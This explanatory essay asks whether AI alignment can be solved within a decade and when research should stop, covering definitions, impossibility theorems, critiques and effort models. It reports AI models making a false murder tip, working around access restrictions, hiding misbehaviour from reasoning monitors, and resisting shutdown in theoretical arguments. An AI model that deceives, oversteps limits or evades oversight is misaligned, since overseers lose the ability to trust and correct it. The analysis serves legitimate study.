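# Will AI alignment be solved within a decade, and when should researchers stop trying?

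## What it would mean to solve alignment, and what it would mean to give up

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. AI companies, government institutes and non-profits now have teams working on the problem. Much of their work prepares for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because such a system could do irreversible harm if it had the wrong aims. People in and around the field disagree about whether alignment will be solved within about a decade and when researchers should stop trying, partly because they mean different things by "solve" and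 "stop".

A small failure shows what the definition covers. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the page's tip form, writing that the sender recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page mentioned no suspect, so there was no description to match, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide detective.

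An Anthropic model made a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, which nobody at the company wanted, but it arguably broke no rule. The instructions quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out ordinary forms. Developers always intend more than they manage to write down, and alignment has to cover the difference. Such failures need not involve malice. Anthropic read the transcript as showing that the model was making up sample content and had no aim of deceiving anyone. Other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) look more wilful because models worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company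 judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but alignment researchers worry about the same gap between intentions and instructions in systems with far more reach.

### Four standards of "solved"

The weakest standard is acceptable behaviour, meaning that models do what their users and developers want. The models people use today mostly meet it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". By this standard the problem is close to solved, despite lapses like the Philadelphia tip, but every new model has to be assessed again.

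Success at this level does not automatically extend to higher levels, because of how developers achieve it. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which samples of a model's output they prefer, and developers train the model towards those. This only works while people can tell good output from bad. In a 2023 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said that GPT-4 could not write code complicated enough to hide a malicious flaw from a reviewer, but that a later model might. He described the task as distinguishing a system that wants to help from one that pretends to when watched, even though the two look identical under observation. A March 2026 forum post, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, criticizes AI companies for now using one word for both making products behave and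 making superintelligence safe, and argues that progress on products makes people complacent about superintelligence.

The next standard up is an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that people can trust to do alignment research about as well as human researchers. OpenAI adopted this goal in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and gave itself four years to reach it. The plan was to build one roughly human-level researcher, check its alignment, then use enormous computing power to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. The plan appeals because humans would never have to align a superintelligence directly. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, still defends the idea in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), arguing that human researchers can read and understand what a human-level colleague is doing.

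Whether AI agents can align their successors is contested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which one generation of agents, together with humans, works out how to align the next and estimates the probability that it is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If that probability is high enough, the new agents go to work on their successors. The weak point is what the paper calls hard-to-supervise, fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test on a small, safe model reveals about a large, dangerous one. Training an agent on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so even honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong.

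There is already evidence on competence, the easier half of this standard. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, which could improve their methods against the benchmarks, while each human submitted a one-shot idea. The methods were also judged on benchmarks fixed in advance, and the tasks that trouble Bowkis and colleagues have no such benchmarks. So AI systems can do part of the job well, but nobody has shown how to trust them with the rest.

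Above this sits the standard most people have in mind when they argue about the subject, an aligned superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives a careful definition with four conditions:

- Humanity avoids a loss of control, in which AI systems acting against their makers' intentions end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- People gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, whether or not they go on to use them.
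- Superintelligent AI agents actually exist.
- People can safely get those agents to do the useful work they are capable of.

This list is demanding but incomplete. One careful developer could meet it while a careless competitor was about to lose control of its own system. In 2023, OpenAI added the social condition that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This condition matters for deciding when to stop, because researchers who couldn't recognise a solution would have no reason to consider their work finished. Leike, Hubinger, and Bowkis and colleagues all describe this version of the problem as unsolved.

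The strongest standard is a guarantee that alignment holds in all conditions. Carlsmith separates several ideas that people conflate here, including safety for the most powerful AI that could ever be built, safety that lasts forever, and AI that fully shares the values humans would reach on ideal reflection. He thinks nobody needs these now, because an aligned superintelligence that was merely adequate could help with whatever came next, including by reporting that it saw no safe way to go further.

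Two people can agree on every fact about current AI and still give opposite answers about the next ten years, because they mean different things by solving alignment. Acceptable behaviour looks achievable in that time, though probably with relapses. A trustworthy automated researcher is plausible if someone finds a way to check the fuzzy parts of its work. Aligning a superintelligence depends on getting that researcher and on how much time remains afterwards. If the impossibility arguments are right, even a century would not be enough to guarantee alignment in all conditions.

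### Four decisions that go by the name of giving up

"Giving up on alignment" is just as loose a phrase. In its narrowest sense, it means that a team drops one approach, which is routine in research. Leike reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to use AI assistance to improve human judgement on fuzzy tasks, and made little progress. If the team had abandoned that approach, the same people would have moved to another, and the loss would have been whatever chance the first had of succeeding.

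An organisation can also change its purpose while keeping its name and much of its money, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did when it turned from technical research to arguing for a halt to AI development. More is lost in a decision like this, because a group with years of shared knowledge takes a long time to rebuild.

A funder may leave because it thinks its money does more good elsewhere, without having any opinion on whether the research is failing. The projects continue if another funder replaces it.

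Nobody has the authority to end the whole field, so if it ended, it would be through many smaller departures, each perhaps reasonable on its own.

These steps therefore require different evidence. A year of flat results might be enough to drop a method but would be a poor reason to close an institute. People also leave the field for reasons other than despair. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current methods will be enough, left an AI safety job in December 2025 because there seemed to be "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

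Stopping alignment research is different from halting AI development, which some people want precisely because alignment is unsolved. Großmann quotes MIRI's 2026 position that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the problem. A halt on those terms would never end unless somebody kept working on alignment. Someone could also decide that the research is hopeless, conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and work to prevent it. In Carlsmith's terms, a world that never builds superintelligent agents has "avoided" the alignment problem, which is a way of not failing at it, though that world may miss out on some of the benefits.

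### Two errors, and a deadline nobody knows

Researchers deciding when to stop can make two mistakes. Premature abandonment means stopping work that would have succeeded in time to matter. Indefinite continuation means that nothing ever triggers a decision to stop, so researchers carry on with work that will not succeed. Premature abandonment is hard to detect afterwards because nobody gets to see the work succeed. Indefinite continuation is comfortable because each year brings papers and partial results, but the researchers could have spent those years on something that worked.

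People can abandon alignment research too early out of optimism as well as pessimism. A company might meet the standard for acceptable behaviour, mistake it for the standard for aligned superintelligence, and wind down the harder research. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar false confidence, in which researchers wrongly believe they have aligned the next system. They distinguish this from cases where researchers know they have not found a solution.

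Indefinite continuation of alignment research is different from indefinite delay, which means holding back advanced AI for as long as it takes until people judge alignment solved. A government could impose an indefinite delay while research thrived, and a doomed research programme could run for decades without delaying AI. If the research is doomed, continuing it wastes the time and money of researchers and their funders, whereas delay postpones whatever superintelligence could do for everybody, such as curing diseases.

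In most sciences the first of these errors would be forgivable, because someone can pick the problem up again later. Fermat's Last Theorem was proved more than 350 years after it was stated. Alignment research can make steady progress every year and still fail, because it has to deliver before somebody builds a system that needs the result. That deadline depends on the progress of AI developers, which alignment researchers cannot control or reliably predict. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the four-year target was a compromise. His team did not know how much time there would be, wanted to finish well before the need arose, and considered four years ambitious but not absurd. "Within a decade" is a similar stand-in for "before superintelligence".

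The deadline also changes what researchers can learn from mistakes. Physicists can correct bad ideas because experiments expose them without doing much harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this where it matters most, since an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to release a misaligned system before anyone caught the error. Garriga-Alonso disagrees, expecting AI to improve smoothly enough that no single new model gains a decisive advantage, which would let people fail many times and recover. Much of the dispute over how hard alignment is concerns whether people will be able to recover from such failures.

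AI progress brings the deadline closer, but it also supplies labour for alignment research. If automated researchers become good enough, most of the alignment work ever done may happen in a short period just before superintelligence arrives, so having few results before then would be a weak reason to quit. Hubinger supports the plan to use such researchers but warns against relying on it entirely, because they might need considerable time to solve the hard parts and companies locked in a race might not wait.

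### The main positions

Leike thinks alignment can be solved soon, because of recent improvements in models and because he believes an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". Others think it can be solved, but not in the time available. Among them is MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, Transformer reports, fears that too little time remains for trial and error. Großmann holds that alignment is unsolvable, in the sense that no one can guarantee an AI system's alignment across open-ended conditions. A fourth view is that alignment is not the kind of problem that gets solved. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a forum essay, compares it to a marriage or an alliance between states, which people maintain and renegotiate for as long as it lasts, but still calls for alignment research to continue.

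## Arguments that alignment research cannot succeed or does harm

Two arguments, if sound, would justify ending alignment research no matter how well it seemed to be going. The first is that the research cannot reach its goal, and the second is that it leaves the world worse off even when it works.

### Großmann's case that alignment is unsolvable

Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the broadest recent argument that alignment is out of reach. The argument begins with the claim that the target is ill-defined, because people want conflicting things and nobody can observe an intention directly. Judging a system by its results does not help. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers would have been delighted. But if Transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging by results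 alone would have to call that system misaligned. Fixing the target in advance avoids this problem, but what people want then changes, partly because of AI. People who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept more independence in them, and so judge the systems by standards the systems helped to change.

Großmann argues that even if someone fixes a target, no one can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use. Limits of computation restrict how well the system can be checked in advance, monitors miss things, and training rewards only an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Rare failures matter too, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

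Even AI systems that each met their targets could together produce a harmful society. Großmann cites work on predictive policing by Ensign and others, in which sending more police to a district led to more recorded crime there, which drew in still more police, even though the records were accurate wherever police went. In experiments by Shen and others, organisations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann admits that none of the experiments on groups of agents established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

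The points about targets and societies are good reasons to think that alignment is not enough to make AI go well, but they don't show that researchers must fail at a narrower aim. Carlsmith's definition of success, for instance, requires people to keep control of AI and get useful work from it, which they could do while disagreeing about much else. The claim about guarantees is a more serious objection because it rests on theorems, which further effort cannot overturn.

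### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can build a system guaranteed to contain a superintelligent machine. The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

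The guard would need a procedure, which Alfonseca and colleagues call Harm, that takes any program and any input and correctly answers, in finite time, whether running the program would hurt people. The guard would block the harmful programs and let the others run. The proof that Harm cannot exist goes like this:

1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something certain to hurt people.
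3. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to hurt people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step, and T can't hurt anyone because it is cut off.
4. Harm, when applied to HaltHarm, therefore answers "yes" exactly when T finishes.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The paper applies this argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people.

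The proof is valid, but Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly. Their guard must stop every dangerous program and also allow everything for which there is no reason to predict harm. The proof does not rule out a guard that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, which would never let a dangerous one through but would not meet their definition. Most people would gladly accept such an overcautious guard if it let through enough useful work, and the theorem does not establish how much it could let through.

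*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that programmers routinely predict some consequences of specific code and can write code that is easier to check. It adds that designers could in principle prevent an AI from running arbitrary programs inside itself. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They argue that engineers could still build provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations and require every run to end in finite time.

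Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would cripple a machine meant to tackle epidemics, poverty or climate change. That is a plausible guess about engineering, and their conclusion depends heavily on it. They also point out that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are right to feel confident for practical purposes. They say it is not obvious whether the same confidence could extend to superintelligence, and computability theory cannot answer that question.

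### Hardness results for neural networks

The halting problem does not strictly apply to the language models in use today, which can take in only so much text and compute with limited precision. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes this point and offers results that do apply, on which Großmann relies. Agarwal considers a procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned and asks for three properties:

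- Soundness, meaning that it never passes a misaligned system.
- Completeness, meaning that it never rejects an aligned one, with a certificate that covers every possible input.
- Tractability, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

Any two of the three are possible together, but Agarwal argues that all three are not. One obstacle is computation. Checking even simple properties of a standard neural network is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case if P differs from NP, which is widely believed but unproved.

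The other obstacle is that tests give limited evidence, which Agarwal illustrates with a toy system. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if it says yes on at least 95% of the range. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they give different answers only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries a number in that gap cannot tell them apart and must pass both or fail both. More tests shrink the gaps but don't close them. With *n* tests, a checker that never passes a misaligned system wrongly rejects aligned systems across a band of thresholds at least 1/(2(*n*+1)) wide, for some positions of the boundary between aligned and misaligned.

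This part of the argument seems weaker than Agarwal suggests, because it assumes a tester who sees only the system's answers. A tester who could look inside the toy system could read its threshold directly. Looking inside a real network with billions of parameters brings back the problem of computation, so the argument depends mostly on the NP-hardness result. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and Agarwal notes that exact checkers are practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers.

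Such tools still seem far from working on a language model. Agarwal trained a network with just 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 across a square region of inputs, then applied a fast, sound checker to larger and larger parts of the region. The checker certified up to 49% of the region but could not reach a verdict on anything larger. That is discouraging for such a small network, although the network scored only 95% on a grid of test points and may really have misbehaved somewhere in the uncertified part.

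Großmann cites other such results, including one by Ball, Gluch and others, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes, much as Agarwal does, that no universal procedure can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably.

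### From a theorem to a decision to stop

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how humanity could stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He answers that the best it can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe, and that this is not good enough when the risk is extinction. He also argues that the burden of proof is on the optimists, because computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in it, and nobody has done this for AI control.

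As a general rule this would be very demanding, since mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries with no assurance that a proof existed. Yampolskiy also writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence", which is hard to reconcile with his claim to have shown that it is unsolvable. And he concentrates on the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover the easier versions too. But a proof that the hardest version is unsolvable would not show that the easier ones are. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and the proof would leave open every case between that program and a self-improving superintelligence. He replies that people will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances, but that is a forecast about what people will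 build, and they might choose not to build such a system.

The theorems concern worst cases, but that alone is not a good reason to dismiss them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers, unlike most AI researchers, must bound the worst outcomes, so the 0.1% of tests that a system fails are more informative than the 99.9% it passes. Großmann likewise defends worst-case analysis for anyone who wants a general guarantee. But safety requires a system to behave well on the worst input it will meet, whereas the theorems are largely about the worst system that a checker might have to examine. Developers only need to check the system they want to release, and they can design it with checking in mind.

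Software engineers already prove properties of particular programs. Under Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result, no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Yet Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 particular open-source libraries. According to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and so far only for single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. "This program will not crash" is also much easier to specify than "this system will not harm people", and developers produce language models by training them, with little control over whether the result is easy to check. Alignment researchers could in principle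 get around the theorems, but they do not yet do so. Agarwal places every current method of evaluating alignment among those that give up soundness.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further, offering five independent proofs that alignment is impossible and a theorem that extends each one from perfect safety to safety with a small margin of error. The theorem answers the objection that impossibility results set too strict a standard, but not the objection about generality, because a result about checking arbitrary systems still concerns arbitrary systems under a looser standard. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, is more constructive. He finds that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people want, is inevitable when there are very many possible situations and only finitely many samples, because the samples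 include too few of the rare situations where failures do serious harm. He concludes that overseers should concentrate on the situations where safety is at stake.

Other theorems imply that alignment is hard, but not that it is impossible. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines two about whether people could shut down a dangerous AI. In the first, Elliott Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that an agent able to prevent someone from pressing its off switch will do so whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when told to because the order changes what it prefers. An AI that received an urgent request to shut down would learn that carrying on might be catastrophic, and if it cared at all about human wishes, it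 would have a further reason to comply. The theorem implies disaster only if the agent is also assumed to be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them.

The second theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of goals that fits its training. Thorstad replies that, under this assumption, an agent would learn nothing from training about new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino snake, but real models generalise better.

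If Thorstad is right that the theorems fail to show that shutdown is hard, they give no reason to despair of solving it, but they also give less reason to work on it. He suggests that his results may make projects to reduce existential risk less attractive to funders. He adds that some solutions carry a "safety tax", a loss of performance. For example, one method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. These agents forgo rewards that a longer run would bring, and the loss can grow without limit. However, his reply to Thornley depends on an agent that cares at least somewhat about what people want, and alignment research aims to produce such agents.

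A theorem that justified stopping alignment research would have to apply to every possible design, just as conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine. It would have to show that any superintelligent system carries a specified and intolerable chance of catastrophe, even if its makers give up some usefulness for safety. It would also have to show that research cannot reduce that chance by much, because a reduction from 20% to 5% would be very valuable even if zero were out of reach. None of the results above establishes this. Without such a theorem, long failure can still raise the estimated probability that a problem is impossible, but it cannot prove it.

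Even a theorem of this kind would mainly be an argument against building superintelligence, and work on weaker systems would go on. Großmann grants that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that the research yields useful insight into how models fail. Großmann wants governments and institutions to invest now in coping with harm from AI rather than wait for a solution that may never come. That might shift some money away from alignment research, but Großmann does not call for ending the research.

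### Whether the research does harm

The oldest argument that alignment research does harm is that it speeds up AI development. People have debated this on effective altruism forums for years. The reasoning is that an AI that does what its users want is a better product. For example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby, so fixing that fault would also make the robot sellable.

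Alignment research could do harm if developers tolerate more risk than society should. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will release a system if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, because most of the people who would suffer are outsiders, while weighing everyone's interests fairly would require a limit of 0.1%. Without alignment research, the chance is 20% and the company holds the system back. If research lowers the chance to 4%, the company releases it, and the world faces a 4% risk instead of none. But if the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 20% to 4%. The argument therefore depends on whether fear of misalignment restrains developers. It is strongest if failures come suddenly, after systems have appeared safe. If failures grow gradually with capability, each improvement in safety reduces the damage.

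One reply is that companies will pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, so outside funders who support it do little good or harm. More abstract research has less commercial value and is less likely to happen without outside funders. Their support for it is therefore more likely to improve safety, but it could also do more harm if the research happens to supply the last step that makes a dangerous system profitable. Another reply is that people unsure of a research programme's value should continue it to keep their options open, because stopping a programme is easier than starting one. A critic on the same forum answered that the opposite is often true, since it is hard to stop work that people are paid to do, especially when outsiders cannot easily judge it. This is how programmes come to continue indefinitely, and the reply about options gives this too little weight.

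A second charge is that alignment research gives false assurance. Bowkis and colleagues fear that AI agents could produce convincing but mistaken safety assessments, and human researchers could do the same on a smaller scale. Agarwal gives the example of OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. The figure was accurate for the company's own test prompts but gave no guarantee about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Großmann also cites findings that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to conceal misbehaviour. These are reasons to abandon particular methods and to state what a test covers, as Agarwal recommends. If the research ended, companies would still want to tell customers that their products were safe, and fewer people would be equipped to contradict them.

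The third charge is that alignment researchers are building tools for censors. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods work for whoever chooses the values. A developer can filter a topic out of the training data, train a model to refuse questions about it, or block answers as they appear, whether the topic is bomb-making or the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. As an example of a private owner using such methods, Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk had the model Grok adjusted to fit his political views, apparently through changes to its standing instructions, some of which also led it to praise Hitler.

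They present an argument for stopping, then reject it. It holds that adults should perhaps be free to ask for what they like, just as nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, researchers should not try to block the tricks that get round a model's safeguards, because those tricks help protect freedom, much as private networks do by letting people evade internet censorship.

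Ball and Hackemann nevertheless oppose a halt. They point to reported suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, to the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists, and to the greater damage that misaligned systems could do as they act with less supervision. They favor instead independent audits, tests that reveal what a model suppresses, and enough competing models that no government or company controls what people can learn. A halt would also do little to stop censors, who already have the methods, could pay to refine them, and could ban foreign models, as China has done. The charge is stronger against work that makes refusals harder to evade, which helps censors directly, than against work on finding out whether a model is hiding its aims, which could help expose censors.

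## Estimating the chance of success when the difficulty is unknown

No theorem settles whether alignment is possible, so researchers and funders have to work with probabilities. These are hard to estimate because nobody knows how much work the problem needs, even to within a factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child would also be hard, but planners could estimate the cost fairly well. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a simple way to reason about problems whose difficulty is less predictable. His examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of human values.

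### A threshold nobody can see

In Cotton-Barratt's model, every problem has a threshold, *D*. Work achieves nothing until total effort reaches *D*, at which point it solves the problem completely. Effort can mean money, researcher-years or both. Since nobody knows *D*, the model needs a probability distribution for it.

Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude has little reason to think that *D* is more likely to lie between 1 and 10 units of effort than between 10 and 100. The simplest distribution that fits this ignorance is log-uniform, which makes each doubling of total effort equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. It needs a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y*, because an endless series of equal chances would add up to more than 1. Before anyone starts work, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is the share of the range, on a logarithmic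 scale, that *z* has covered:

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Now suppose that total effort has reached *z* without a solution. If people would have recognised a solution, *D* must be greater than *z*. Removing the part of the range below *z* and rescaling the rest gives the chance of success by some later total *z*′:

ln(*z*′/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

The chance that the very next unit of effort succeeds is then 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)).

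The main alternative is a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After *z* units without success, the next unit succeeds with probability α/*z*, where the constant α sets how quickly the tail thins out. The chance of success by *z*′ is 1 − (*z*/*z*′)^α. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced their work, a Pareto distribution gives more reason to concentrate on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

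Both formulas have *z* in the denominator, so the next unit of effort is worth less the more work has already been done. Both also assume a solution exists. A reader who doubts this needs to multiply the result by the probability that the problem is solvable.

Neither formula is reliable over very short periods. Fusion might need almost any amount of further work, but physicists can see that they are not close enough for an extra $100 to finish it today. Similarly, alignment researchers might be sure that they will fail this year and still have a reasonable chance of succeeding within ten years.

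### How much failure should discourage

Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is solvable, meaning that it is possible to build an aligned superintelligence with a tolerable risk of failure. Suppose also that, if alignment is solvable, the difficulty *D* is log-uniformly distributed between 1 and 1,000 times the effort so far. These numbers are only illustrative.

Imagine 300 equally likely worlds, with alignment unsolvable in 90 and solvable in 210. The range from 1 to 1,000 contains three tenfold steps, so 70 of the solvable worlds fall in each step. Increasing total effort tenfold therefore succeeds in 70 of the 300 worlds, or 23%.

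If that fails, 230 worlds remain, and alignment is solvable in 140 of them, so the probability that it is solvable drops from 70% to 61%. But the next tenfold increase would succeed in 70 of the 230, or 30%, which is higher than before. The chance of success rises because the failure has ruled out part of the range in which the solution could lie.

This encouraging result depends on the upper bound. A Pareto distribution with the same 23% chance of success at the first step has an α of about 0.18. Under this distribution, if the problem is solvable, every tenfold increase has a one-in-three chance of success, however many have already failed. The probability that the problem is solvable again falls to 61% after the first failure, so the chance of success at the next step falls to 20%.

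| Total effort without success | Log-uniform: solvable | Log-uniform: next tenfold succeeds | Pareto: solvable | Pareto: next tenfold succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 70% | 23% | 70% | 23% |
| 10 | 61% | 30% | 61% | 20% |
| 100 | 44% | 44% | 51% | 17% |

Two people who agree on today's odds of success could react in opposite ways to the same failure, one becoming more hopeful about the next attempt and the other less. They cannot settle who is right from the record of failure, because they disagree about how much difficulty lies beyond anything researchers have tried.

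Under both the log-uniform and Pareto assumptions, though, the return on each unit of effort falls as work continues. If the effort so far is one unit, the first tenfold increase adds nine units, each of which provides a 2.6% chance of success on average. The second adds 90 units, each of which provides about 0.34% under the log-uniform assumption and 0.23% under the Pareto. The return per unit therefore falls by a factor of nearly eight under the log-uniform and more than eleven under the Pareto. A funder could reasonably become more confident of eventual success and still spend the next dollar elsewhere.

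A single best guess of the difficulty would hide this uncertainty. In the example, someone whose best guess was 30 times the effort so far would expect a tenfold increase to fail, and someone whose best guess was eight times would expect it to succeed. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the forum writer finm (2024) warns that people working on alignment can rely on a guess like the second and overestimate the chance that their own efforts will decide the outcome. finm recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's efforts will probably not decide the outcome but judging that a small chance still justifies them. Cotton-Barratt replied that a pessimistic best guess can cause the opposite error, because it ignores the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks.

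Uncertainty can also reduce the value of effort when people suspect the outcome is nearly settled. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. The effort's effect on the probability *p* is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and tiny near 0% or 100%. If the true chance is 50%, this factor is 0.25. If the true chance is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average chance is still 50%, but the factor is only 0.0475, about a fifth as large. The paper is about whether humanity will reach a very good future, and this adjustment cut its estimate of the effect of extra work by about 60%. The same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks alignment will be either easy or practically impossible.

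### From effort to years

The formulas depend on total effort, so a forecast for the next decade requires assuming how fast effort will grow. If annual effort has long grown at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate. At 25% a year, total effort rises about ninefold in ten years, which gives a 23% chance of success in the log-uniform example. If annual effort stayed at today's level after growing at that rate, the total would only triple and the chance would be 11%. If the total doubled every year, it would exceed 1,000 times today's level within the decade, which covers the example's whole range and gives the full 70%.

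These differences are larger than most disagreements about how hard alignment is. Doubling alignment effort every year for a decade would be nearly impossible with human researchers alone, but it is conceivable if AI systems can do much of the work. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI labour counts towards that effort.

The chance of success also depends on the deadline. If superintelligence arrives in four years, 25% annual growth gives a 9% chance of solving alignment first, and yearly doubling gives 28%. Faster AI progress could both raise the growth rate and shorten the time available, so its overall effect on the odds is unclear.

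### What mathematical conjectures suggest

Checking such numbers against experience requires a large set of research problems with known starting dates, including unsolved ones. Mathematical conjectures come close to meeting this requirement. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, AI Impacts, 2020) used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate what fraction remained open after a given number of years. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. At that rate, an open conjecture of any age has about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade.

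An earlier study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), suggests slightly better odds. It examined 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had proved or refuted 60. A rate of 1% a year fits the data reasonably well, which means an average wait of 100 years and about a 10% chance of resolution per decade. But several other distributions fit about as well, and Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data could not support a meaningful prediction, because growth in the number of mathematicians hid the underlying pattern.

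They nevertheless offered a best guess of 41% that someone would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024, which nobody did. The figure seems to be the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem was posed. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate implies only about a 11% chance for the remaining 12 years. People make a similar mistake about alignment if they estimate the chance of success from the start of the field and forget to exclude the years that have already passed without success.

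Both datasets contain only conjectures famous enough to be remembered. Bergal notes that the solution rate could look too high if people more readily remember old conjectures that were solved, or too low if especially hard ones become more famous. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures solved within a few years or decades are missing. A young field like alignment probably has a larger share of these ordinary problems than the datasets do.

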